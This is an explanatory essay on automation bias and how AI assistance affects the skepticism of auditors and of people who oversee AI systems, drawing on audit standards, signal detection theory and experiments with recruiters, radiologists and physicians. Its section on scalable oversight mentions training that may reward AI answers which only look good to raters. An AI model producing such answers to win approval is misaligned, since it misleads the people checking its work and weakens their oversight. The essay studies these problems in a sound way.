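# Whether AI Assistance Erodes the Skepticism of the Humans Who Check It

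## Auditors, AI overseers and the help they are given

Professional skepticism is an auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and to assess evidence critically. Auditors have used software to check accounts for decades, and accounting researchers have long run experiments on whether such help makes auditors more or less skeptical. The same question now applies to people who judge the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of that work has become too long or too difficult for a person to judge unaided, so the help often comes from another AI. A capable assistant lets both groups get through far more material, but they may also stop looking for problems themselves.

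### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the yearly accounts of what it earned, spent, owns and owes. Investors and lenders rely on these statements but cannot check the company's books themselves, and the managers have an interest in how the figures look because a bonus or bank loan may depend on them. So an outside accountant, the auditor, examines the statements and publishes an opinion on them.

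In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditing. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is an error or fraud in the accounts, and it is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of the people who use them. An auditor therefore need not catch a £40 mistake in a large retailer's stationery costs. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. *AS 1000*, its standard on auditors' general duties, places the obligation to protect investors above the auditor's relationship with the company's management and requires auditors to be independent of the company in both fact and appearance.

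On an audit team, junior staff do much of the testing: they match invoices to payments, count stock, and record what they found in working papers. An audit senior, usually someone with a few years' experience, runs the daily work and reviews those papers. Above the senior are a manager and the engagement partner, who is responsible for the whole audit. Canadian firms also have more experienced people review the work of less experienced ones, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *3071 Review of audit work and documentation*. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, reviewers must check whether the team did the work, whether the work met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. Every team member is also responsible for raising concerns about significant accounting issues. Even without software, a reviewer reads a colleague's account of an invoice and decides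 whether to look at the invoice itself.

Auditors have to doubt the client without presuming guilt. The PCAOB tells them not to assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. The FRC accepts that an auditor cannot forget years of honest dealing with a client, but it does not allow her to settle for weaker evidence because she believes the managers are honest. Auditors need this doubt because much of their evidence comes from the client, and a manager who wants to deceive them will try to supply documents that look right.

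Auditors need to question the evidence itself, because most of it is persuasive rather than conclusive. They may accept a document as genuine until something suggests otherwise, and then they must investigate. The FRC gives the example of a large amount in the accounts that is supported only by a single, easily forged document, at a company that already shows other signs of fraud risk. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider their own possible bias.

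The FRC's auditing standard *ISA (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021) lists over-reliance on automated tools among the obstacles to skepticism, along with tight budgets and deadlines. It also names automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. The standard applies the term to auditors who favor the output even when their own reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it.

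Auditors have since adopted AI quickly. In Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026), Arno Schalck, technology chief of the accounting group PIA, describes hundreds of AI checks on a single engagement file, sometimes more than a thousand. In November 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, carried out its first AI-based audit of a company listed in the UK. According to The Irish Times in *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG said the AI had asked better questions about some of the client's finances than its own accountants had, though people still had to intervene. The FRC, the regulator, told firms in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that they remain as accountable as before for the tools they deploy and for the quality of the audit.

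### Scalable oversight

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgment. People rate the system's answers, and training makes answers of the highly rated sort more likely. The method assumes that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training may reward answers that only look good, a danger that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Scalable oversight is the name for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check well unaided, usually with AI help. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean coping with a large volume of work.)

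Suppose someone who is not a tax lawyer has to judge whether an AI correctly answered a landlord's question about deducting the cost of a new roof from her taxes. The answer is two fluent pages long, with figures and the names of statutes. Without help, the judge could spend an afternoon searching the web or simply judge the answer by its tone. The developer therefore provides a second AI, which breaks the answer into separate claims, suggests what to look up for each, and points out one passage that seems to rest on a repealed rule.

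The second AI's criticism may help her a great deal, because she can look up whether one rule is still in force more easily than she can judge a two-page answer. But the second AI may be wrong about the rule, or may miss the real error three paragraphs later, and she knows no more about the tax law in the criticism than about the tax law in the answer. Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on people being able to settle the smaller question themselves.

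*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this case. Participants judged long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and could search online to verify them. One group also received structured guidance for that research, written by the same model. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The paper describes the general situation as a trusted but weaker judge overseeing a stronger, untrusted model and trying to get useful work out of it.

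### Summaries, triage and verdicts

The kinds of help that checkers get differ in how much of the evidence they still see. With a summary, the checker reads the tool's account instead of the documents behind it. In triage, the tool sorts items into those a person should examine and those that may pass. A verdict proposes the conclusion, and a critique is a verdict on one point, arguing that something specific is wrong.

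In a hypothetical audit, the company being audited received 12,000 supplier invoices last year. Twelve of them, one a month, came from a consultancy. Each was for £9,900, just below the £10,000 at which a bill needs a director's signature, and none described the work done. This is a red flag, a sign of possible error or fraud. An experienced audit senior who saw the twelve invoices side by side would probably question them.

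If the software gives her a summary, she reads two pages on spending by category, the largest suppliers and the changes since last year. The consultancy's bills are included in professional fees, which rose by 3 percent. Nothing on the two pages is false, but they don't show the pattern. However carefully she reads them, she would have to open the invoices to see it.

With triage, the software scores every invoice for risk and passes her the 150 that score highest. She reads the originals of those 150 as carefully as ever. If the consultancy's invoices are among them, she is more likely to catch them than before, because she no longer has to read thousands of routine ones. If they scored low, perhaps because the amounts were ordinary and the payments prompt, she never sees them.

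If the auditor is given a verdict, she sees the twelve invoices beside a note saying that they agree with the contract and the bank records and need no further work. She has everything she would need to object, but whether she notices a problem depends on whether she studies the invoices or the note. A critique might instead point out that the junior who tested the invoices never asked who had approved them. That is a good lead, but it may also make her think the junior got nothing else wrong.

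The FRC has published hypothetical cases of the same kinds. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm uses a language model to summarize the minutes of a client's board meetings, but its auditors must still read the minutes, with the summary as a guide. The firm considers dropping that requirement but keeps it because it doubts that current models would produce good enough summaries every time. In a second example, on triage, a model extracts signs of risk from sales contracts, such as bonus or refund terms, a separate component turns them into a score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the sorting contract by contract. On verdicts, the FRC warns that an auditor may treat a risk-assessment tool's output as the conclusion, when its designers meant it to inform the auditor's own conclusion.

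A checker can use a tool's triage to find problems beyond the items it picked. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) illustrates this with another invented case. A tool flags certain journal entries, the records in a company's books, because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time of day. The auditors follow them up and find the amounts correct. They then reason that the similar entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones, and check those too. The descriptions turn out to be wrong, though the transactions are genuine. The team found this only because it asked why the tool had flagged the first entries.

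The same division holds when the work under review is a set of AI answers. Suppose a chatbot gave a thousand answers last week, and one of them, clear and well organized, states the wrong dose of a medicine for a child. A person who oversees the chatbot might get a report on all thousand that describes the answers to health questions as "mostly accurate". She might get only the fifty answers about which a checking AI is least confident, which will include the wrong dose only if the checking AI was unsure about that answer. Or she might get the answer itself, labeled "accurate", with a paragraph of reasons.

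Jain and colleagues built a working version of the last two arrangements. Their checking model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and rates the sentence. They run it many times on each sentence and use the agreement among the runs as a measure of confidence. The model's rating stands if confidence is above a threshold, and the remaining sentences go to human raters, who can be shown more or less of the model's work. A rater who sees only the search results and quotations draws her own conclusion from them, while one who also sees the model's rating can accept or reject it. Many real tools combine forms of help in this way, and good performance in one form can hide a failure in another.

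### What counts as a loss

The question is under what conditions a checker who has help from a tool catches fewer errors than the same person would without it, or than the tool would alone. Catching an error here means noticing it and then acting on it, such as by testing further or telling a superior.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, a set of accounts contains 100 errors, and a tool, a person, and the same person with the tool each look for them.

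| Who checks | Caught, of the 80 errors the tool finds | Caught, of the 20 errors the tool misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Person with tool | 70 | 2 | 72 |

With the tool's help, this person catches 72 errors instead of 60. Yet the tool alone would have caught 80, so her involvement means eight fewer errors are caught. Complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone, would require a total above 80. Recchia and colleagues argue that a scalable oversight method must likewise do better than simply accepting the model's answers.

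The middle column matters most for skepticism. Of the 20 errors that the tool misses, the person used to catch 12 and now catches 2. A firm that tracked only totals would not notice this decline, because her total went up. How bad this is depends on what the 20 errors are. If they are random slips, the firm has still gained. If somebody has learned which invoices the tool lets pass and writes invoices to match, the ten errors she no longer catches may be the ones that an audit is meant to find.

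A fair comparison also has to hold false alarms and time equal. A checker who objects to everything will catch every error but raise many false alarms. No senior can read 12,000 invoices in a week, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect tool may be no check at all. Schalck argues in the Nyenrode article that even if only 90 percent of the automated checks are correct, many of them are checks that nobody used to perform. Niels van Nieuw Amerongen, a professor at the university, replies in effect that the tool also changes the person using it, who is tempted to accept well-written, ready-made text at face value. Their points concern different columns of the table, so both could be right.

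### Why look to auditing

Auditors are professionals trained to check other people's work, with legal duties that specify what they must doubt. Accounting researchers have run controlled experiments on them for decades. A researcher writes a case about an imaginary company, plants a problem in it, and gives it to working auditors, randomly varying one feature, such as whether advice comes from software or a human specialist. Because she planted the problem, the researcher can tell who missed it, whereas nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed on a real audit. Jain and colleagues point out that much other research on people working with AI relies on stylized tasks such as predicting incomes or classifying images. Auditors in these experiments do a version of their own job. How closely their behavior resembles that of people who oversee an AI, often without a comparable license or legal duty,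 is a separate question.

The main weakness of the audit experiments is that most use short hypothetical cases. A participant reads a few pages, sees what the tool produced, and answers some questions. She has no history with the client, no partner waiting for the file, and no bookkeeper to ask what a payment was for. She may check more carefully than she does at work because she knows she is in a study, or less carefully because nobody loses money if she is wrong.

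## What skepticism is and when less checking is reasonable

An auditor who catches fewer errors after she starts using an AI tool may have become less skeptical, or she may have sensibly decided that some checks are no longer worth the time. To tell which, a researcher needs a measurable definition of skepticism and a standard for how much checking is enough.

### How much doubt the standards ask for

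The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards on which the UK's are based. Its definition of professional skepticism includes a questioning mind, critical assessment, and alertness to conditions that may indicate error or fraud, according to the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025). The American definition is similar, but the PCAOB adds that an auditor may not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive and must weigh evidence both for and against managers' claims.

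An auditor with neutral doubt begins with no view on whether the managers are honest, while one with presumptive doubt assumes some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise. A neutral auditor who saw the consultancy's twelve invoices for £9,900 would ask what the consultancy did and accept a well-documented answer. An auditor with presumptive doubt would suspect the documents too, and might want confirmation from outside the company before accepting the answer.

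Both boards ask for something close to neutral doubt, but the IAASB has recently removed some of the reassurance in its rules. When it revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, some respondents wanted the standard to require a "suspicious mindset". The board refused, according to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). It also left out words such as "challenge" to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones, which set out to investigate fraud.

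The board deleted two passages from its fraud standard. One required auditors to stay skeptical whatever their past experience of the managers' honesty. Some respondents wanted to keep it because it reminded auditors to set aside their beliefs about the managers, but the board thought it drew attention away from the current audit. The other passage let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason not to. Accounting firms feared that deleting it would seem to widen their duty to authenticate documents. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from its general standard, but the board left that to a separate project. The revised fraud standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

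Accounting researchers have split along a similar line. In a 2009 review, Mark Nelson leaned toward presumptive doubt, treating auditors as skeptical when their judgments and decisions reflect a heightened view of the risk that a claim in the accounts is wrong, given what they know. Kathy Hurtt took a neutral view in 2010, describing a skeptical auditor as one who suspends judgment until she has enough evidence to decide.

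How researchers define skepticism affects who scores well in an experiment. In *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) say that most researchers count an auditor as more skeptical if she rates the risk higher or demands more evidence. They warn that research focused on getting auditors to demand more evidence may lead to costlier audits that are no better.

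### Traits, states, judgments and actions

Hurtt built a questionnaire of 30 statements to measure skepticism as a lasting trait. It covers six characteristics, including a questioning mind, a willingness to suspend judgment and a desire for knowledge. Respondents rate how far statements such as "I think that learning is exciting" apply to them. Some international audit firms give staff their scores and urge low scorers to be more skeptical, as Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey report in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*.

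Nolder and Kadous doubt that such general statements predict much. Somebody who finds learning exciting may still not ask for a second document about a particular loan. The two researchers would instead measure skepticism as a temporary state in a given situation. That state includes how the auditor handles the evidence, such as whether she looks for anything that would prove her wrong, and what she believes and feels about a particular claim, such as fear that she has too little evidence for it. It changes with the task, though a way of thinking that starts in one task can carry over to the next until something prompts a change.

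Traits still seem to matter. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) summarizes a study in which auditors with higher trait scores showed more skepticism by detecting inconsistencies when they reviewed audit files. In another study it describes, higher risk made everyone more skeptical but had a larger effect on auditors with low trait scores. A tool that clears invoices probably affects an auditor's state of skepticism before it affects the trait. An auditor could score high on Hurtt's questionnaire and still spend months accepting cleared invoices without questioning them.

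Nelson's model also separates skeptical judgment from skeptical action. An auditor makes a skeptical judgment when she recognizes that something may be wrong and may need more work. She takes a skeptical action when she changes what she does as a result, for instance by testing more invoices or telling the manager. In Nelson's model, her incentives, traits, knowledge and experience influence both, as well as whether the judgment leads to action. Hurtt and several colleagues took up the distinction in 2013 and added the influence of the client, the evidence and the working environment. The distinction matters because later experiments show that auditors sometimes notice a problem and do nothing about it.

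People can also check more without becoming measurably more suspicious. In an experiment reported in *Client data files and auditor skepticism*, 97 accounting professionals with audit experience examined a client's list of unpaid customer bills. Some lists contained minor errors, and some included a lot of irrelevant information. Minor errors made participants rate a misstatement as more likely and ask for a larger sample, which is reasonable because errors suggest careless bookkeeping. When the list had errors, adding irrelevant information made participants ask for a still larger sample, although it gave them no new reason for concern and did not significantly raise their ratings of how likely a misstatement was. A researcher who counted only sample sizes would have credited them with skepticism they may not have had.

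An earlier version of the task, which tracked the eye movements of 37 students, suggests why. The students' eyes stopped more often on lists with errors, and even more often when those lists were also crowded. The researchers take this as a sign that the lists were harder to read, and people tend to trust information less when it is hard to read.

### Doubting everything, and doubting a machine that is right

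Skepticism has to mean more than seeing risk and demanding evidence. If that were enough, an auditor who queried all 12,000 of a company's invoices would get the highest possible score. She would query the consultancy's twelve invoices, but she would treat them the same way as a bill for printer paper, so her manager couldn't tell from her queries where to look. She would not have critically assessed anything, and she would in effect be assuming that the company's managers are dishonest, which the PCAOB forbids.

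A second auditor's software correctly warns her that the client has set aside too little money for customers who will never pay. She blames a fault in the model and accepts the finance director's figure, so her doubt about the software leaves her more trusting of the client. Nolder and Kadous tie skeptical attitudes to particular targets: the managers' claims and the evidence for them. By that standard, doubting a tool makes an auditor more skeptical of the accounts only when the tool's output supported them.

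Now suppose the software had correctly approved the figure, and she reworked it by hand and got the same result. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* uses the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate doubt that takes time but finds no misstatement. Whether her rework was appropriate depends on what she could have known beforehand, such as whether there was a red flag and how often the software goes wrong. The result alone cannot show whether a check was appropriate, because most accounts are sound and so most good checks find nothing. The paper cites a study of 160 audit sampling tests in which nearly 60 percent found no misstatement. Of the 112 audit seniors in the paper's own experiment, 26 percent had never detected a material misstatement.

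### Ability to tell, and willingness to object

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from work on radar, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and how much it takes to make her object. The theory assumes that each item gives her a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound invoices look odd and some false ones look fine. The reviewer picks a threshold and flags every item whose impression exceeds it.

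Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer examines 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, once alone and once with an AI's help.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| Sound items flagged, of 950 | 95 (10%) | 38 (4%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| Threshold, c | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The 80 percent is her hit rate and the 10 percent her false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one:

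d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

The threshold is measured from the point halfway between those averages:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

A reviewer with a threshold of 0 is equally likely to miss a faulty item and to flag a sound one. A positive threshold means she is reluctant to object. With the AI, the same calculations give a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.00 and a threshold of 0.75.

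So the reviewer has lost hardly any of her ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, but she has become much less willing to object. If she kept her new sensitivity and went back to flagging 10 percent of sound items, she would catch about 38 of the 50 faulty ones. A course on spotting faulty invoices would therefore do little for her, because roughly eight of her ten extra misses come from her higher threshold for objecting and two from weaker discrimination.

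The higher threshold may even be an improvement. She misses ten more faults but raises 57 fewer false alarms, so she does better overall if a missed fault is less than 5.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely for a misprinted address but not for an invented supplier. The rise in her overall accuracy from 89.5 to 94.2 percent doesn't show whether the higher threshold is better, because a reviewer who never flagged anything would score 95 percent.

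Even when she works alone, 95 of the 135 items she flags have no fault, because faults are rare. Auditors face the same difficulty. Most red flags turn out to concern sound accounts, which *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* calls a false positive paradox.

When a reviewer works with an AI, the hits and false alarms result from both of their work, so sensitivity and the total number of errors caught can stay the same while she contributes less.

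### When a check costs more than it saves

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), the engineering psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki applied similar reasoning to people who monitor automated machinery. They argued that a missed fault does not show that an operator was complacent. An operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults. To show that she was complacent, a researcher must show that she looked less often than the best schedule required. On this view, an auditor who rarely checks a tool that almost never errs may be checking as often as she should.

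How often she should check depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Let p be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, d the chance that a check catches a wrong answer (no relation to d′), L the loss from a wrong answer that gets through, and k the cost of a check. A check is worth making when

p · d · L > k

Suppose a check costs £20 and catches 60 percent of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that gets through costs £1,000. If p is the probability that the tool is wrong, a check saves p × 0.6 × £1,000 on average, which exceeds £20 when p is more than 3.33 percent.

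| Tool's error rate | Does the reviewer check? | Cost of checking, per item | Items left wrong | Cost of errors, per item | Total cost, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | Yes | £20 | 1.36% | £13.60 | £33.60 |
| 3.2% | No | £0 | 3.2% | £32 | £32 |

The tool is slightly better and the reviewer's total cost has fallen by £1.60 an item, but more than twice as many items are now wrong. The reviewer's firm gains slightly if it pays for both the checks and the errors. But if other people bear the errors, they are much worse off, and the tool's error rate would have to fall from 3.2 to 1.36 percent to undo their loss.

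In auditing, other people bear much of the loss from an error. Suppose an error costs investors £1,000 but costs the auditor only £200, through a reprimand or a lost client. She would then stop checking at any error rate below 16.7 percent. Between 3.3 and 16.7 percent, she would skip checks whose total benefit exceeds their cost, even if she were attentive and did not trust the machine too much. Telling her to be more careful would not change this incentive.

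The rule also leaves out the harm a check does when the reviewer overturns a right answer. If she did so for 2 percent of right answers, and each such mistake also cost £1,000, this would add about £19 to the average cost of a check. At an error rate of 3.4 percent, she would then do better to accept the tool's answers without checking them.

People do seem to check more when checking is easier or when errors matter more. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five studies with 731 participants. In most of the studies, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier research had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of mind. In these studies, explanations did help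 when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to verify. Participants also followed wrong answers less often when they could earn more by being right. In the terms of the rule, k was low in the first case and L was high in the second. A maze is a favorable case, though, because anyone who traces the path can be sure whether it reaches the exit, while an auditor who checks an estimate of future losses can't be sure whether it is right.

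### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

If people check less as a tool improves, a better tool could make them worse at the job. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua modeled how this could happen and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The machine's precision, a, determines how the scores are distributed. Good candidates' scores have the density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores have the density a·(1−s)^(a−1). When a is 1, the score carries no information. As a grows, good candidates' scores gather near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. The recruiter can study the application at a cost C, which in the model always leads to the right decision. She does so only when the score leaves her unsure enough, meaning that the probability that the candidate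 is good lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose that half the candidates are good and C is a tenth of the value of a right decision. The model then gives these results:

| Precision, a | Machine alone is wrong | Applications the recruiter studies | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

As *a* rises from 2 to 3, the machine makes half as many mistakes but the final decisions get worse, because the recruiter now accepts many scores she used to look into. Once the machine is good enough, the final decisions improve again.

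Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters for the experiment at their usual hourly rates. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and had to decide, on mathematical ability alone, whom to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The other three had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. Only the last 32, judged without feedback, counted, and accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20.

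Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate spent more time on each application than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate, and followed its advice less often. They also scored higher, though the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the decisions alone. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. With the better AI or a perfect one, they did worse than less experienced recruiters, apparently because they overrode its advice more often.

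The effect on decisions was small. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. Dell'Acqua also found that either AI helped on average. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which made the experiment widely known, reports instead that recruiters with the better AI decided worse than recruiters with none.

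Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. He thinks the recruiters with the better AI were too vigilant. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted all its advice, so their interventions lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Dell'Acqua did estimate that recruiters became less accurate when they followed the better AI more often. But that estimate comes from comparing two groups that differed in both AI quality and effort, so it cannot isolate the effect of following advice.

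The model also assumes that a recruiter who studies an application always gets it right, whereas the real recruiters, working alone, were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could improve on an AI that was right 85 percent of the time only if they could tell which of its answers to question, and they mostly could not. More effort might have led them to make more wrong corrections.

Collins also points out that one group read that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He is more confident in the finding about time and effort. That finding is the one relevant to the rule for checking, since it shows that people who believe their tool is better check it less. The experiment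 gives much weaker evidence that they make worse decisions than they would have with a poorer tool.

### Stopping too soon

The main objection to this defense of reduced checking is that the reviewer learns p, the tool's error rate, largely by checking. Suppose she stopped when the rate was 3.2 percent, and it then rises to 8 percent because the supplier updates the tool or a dishonest bookkeeper works out which invoices it passes. A check would now save £48 and cost £20, so by her own rule she should start again. But she sees no errors because she isn't checking, so she has no reason to resume. Of every 1,000 items, 80 will be wrong, compared with 32 if she checked.

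She is worse off than a reviewer who checks too much, who eventually notices because the checks keep finding nothing. A reviewer who checks too little can keep an apparently spotless record for years, unless a customer complains or the company collapses.

A defender of the rule can reply that it undercounts the value of a check. Besides possibly catching an error in the current item, a check tells the reviewer something about the tool's error rate, p, which she can use for every later item. If she expects to rely on the tool for a long time, she should count that value too and keep checking some items, such as a few chosen at random, even when p is below 3.33 percent. The objection therefore rules out stopping checks altogether, but not reducing them.

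The reply seems right, but an individual auditor may have little reason to act on it. Her firm benefits from knowing how often the tool errs, but the checking uses hours from her own time budget, and a check that finds nothing looks like wasted time to her supervisor.

An average error rate can also mislead her. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 invoices are in foreign currencies, and the tool gets 23 percent of those wrong but only 1 percent of the other 900. The overall error rate is 3.2 percent, so she would check nothing if she applied the rule to that rate. But if she applied it to the foreign invoices separately, she would check all of them, because each check saves £138 on average.

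So p should be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, given everything she can see about it. The standards require much the same of auditors, who must stay alert to signs of error or fraud, because such a sign is a reason to raise p for that item. But she has to see the sign first, and an auditor who reviews the consultancy's invoices one at a time has little reason to raise p for any of them.

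## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Under the rule for checking, a reviewer weighs a tool's answer by how likely it is to be wrong. In practice, the reviewer may give the answer too much weight or too little. Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is accepting a wrong answer from the tool, as when an audit senior accepts the software's note clearing the consultancy's twelve invoices. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not point to it.

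Now suppose the software reports that nobody at the company approved the invoices. She dismisses this as a glitch, though she would have investigated if a colleague had told her the same thing. She is showing algorithm aversion, which means discounting advice because it comes from a machine and not a person.

Researchers can't diagnose either bias from one decision, because people also accept wrong advice and ignore right advice from other people. They need a group that gets the same advice from a person to show that the machine made the difference, and a group that gets no advice to show that the advice did harm. Most experiments on these biases make only one of the two comparisons, and some make neither.

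### The same work from a tool and from a colleague

In *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, Peters (2022) predicted that auditors would let an automated tool's signals replace their own search for information. In his experiment, auditors relied on identical work from either an automated tool or a member of the audit team, and they were less skeptical when the tool had done it. Peters released the study as a working paper and included it in the doctoral dissertation he defended in June 2023.

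Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions* reports the effect for structured audit tasks, which have well-defined steps and leave little room for judgment. Auditors have some reason to trust software with these tasks, since it doesn't make mistakes out of boredom. So the result doesn't show which group doubted the right amount. The auditors may have been too easy on the tool or too hard on their colleague. But the work was identical, so the difference in doubt must have come from what they believed about who did it.

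Peters then tried to put the auditors in a counterarguing mindset, in which people come up with reasons why a claim might be wrong. This way of thinking can carry over from one task to another. An auditor in this mindset might look at the consultancy's cleared invoices and ask whether the contract could be genuine even though nobody ever did the work. The mindset reduced the tool's effect on skepticism.

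Peters also tested whether auditors who had relied on a tool stayed less vigilant in later tasks, and found no evidence that they did. This is mildly reassuring, because with such a spillover, automating a firm's invoice matching might also make its auditors less careful about a loan estimate that involved no software. But one experiment that finds no effect can't rule out a spillover, and it can't show what happens after months of using the tool.

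### Doctors who received wrong answers

Medical researchers have tested commission errors more directly, by planting wrong answers and measuring how much worse doctors do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

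The last column of the table combines the published percentages, weighting them for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced did, but they still got more than half wrong. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. The most experienced group did only about as well as copying.

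All the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. It also didn't test the same wrong suggestions from a human colleague. A radiologist who had found nothing wrong with the first ten suggestions had some reason to trust the next one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors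 in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first. Half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the gaps on the cases with errors were roughly 28 and 37 points. Only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

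Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it. The trial can't test whether it did, because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, which did include a baseline of people working without help. In this simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice helped greatly, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy below that baseline. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify, as expected from the rule for checking.

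Doctors have made similar mistakes with much older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners they did not need. How often people accept a wrong answer varies a great deal from one task to another.

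The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, cites the mammogram experiment among its sources on automation bias, which also include a study of national security decisions and a systematic review of how the difficulty of verification affects the bias. The concern has support from several fields, but the medical evidence is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) appraised nine medical studies, including the mammogram experiment and the trial of trained physicians. He concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

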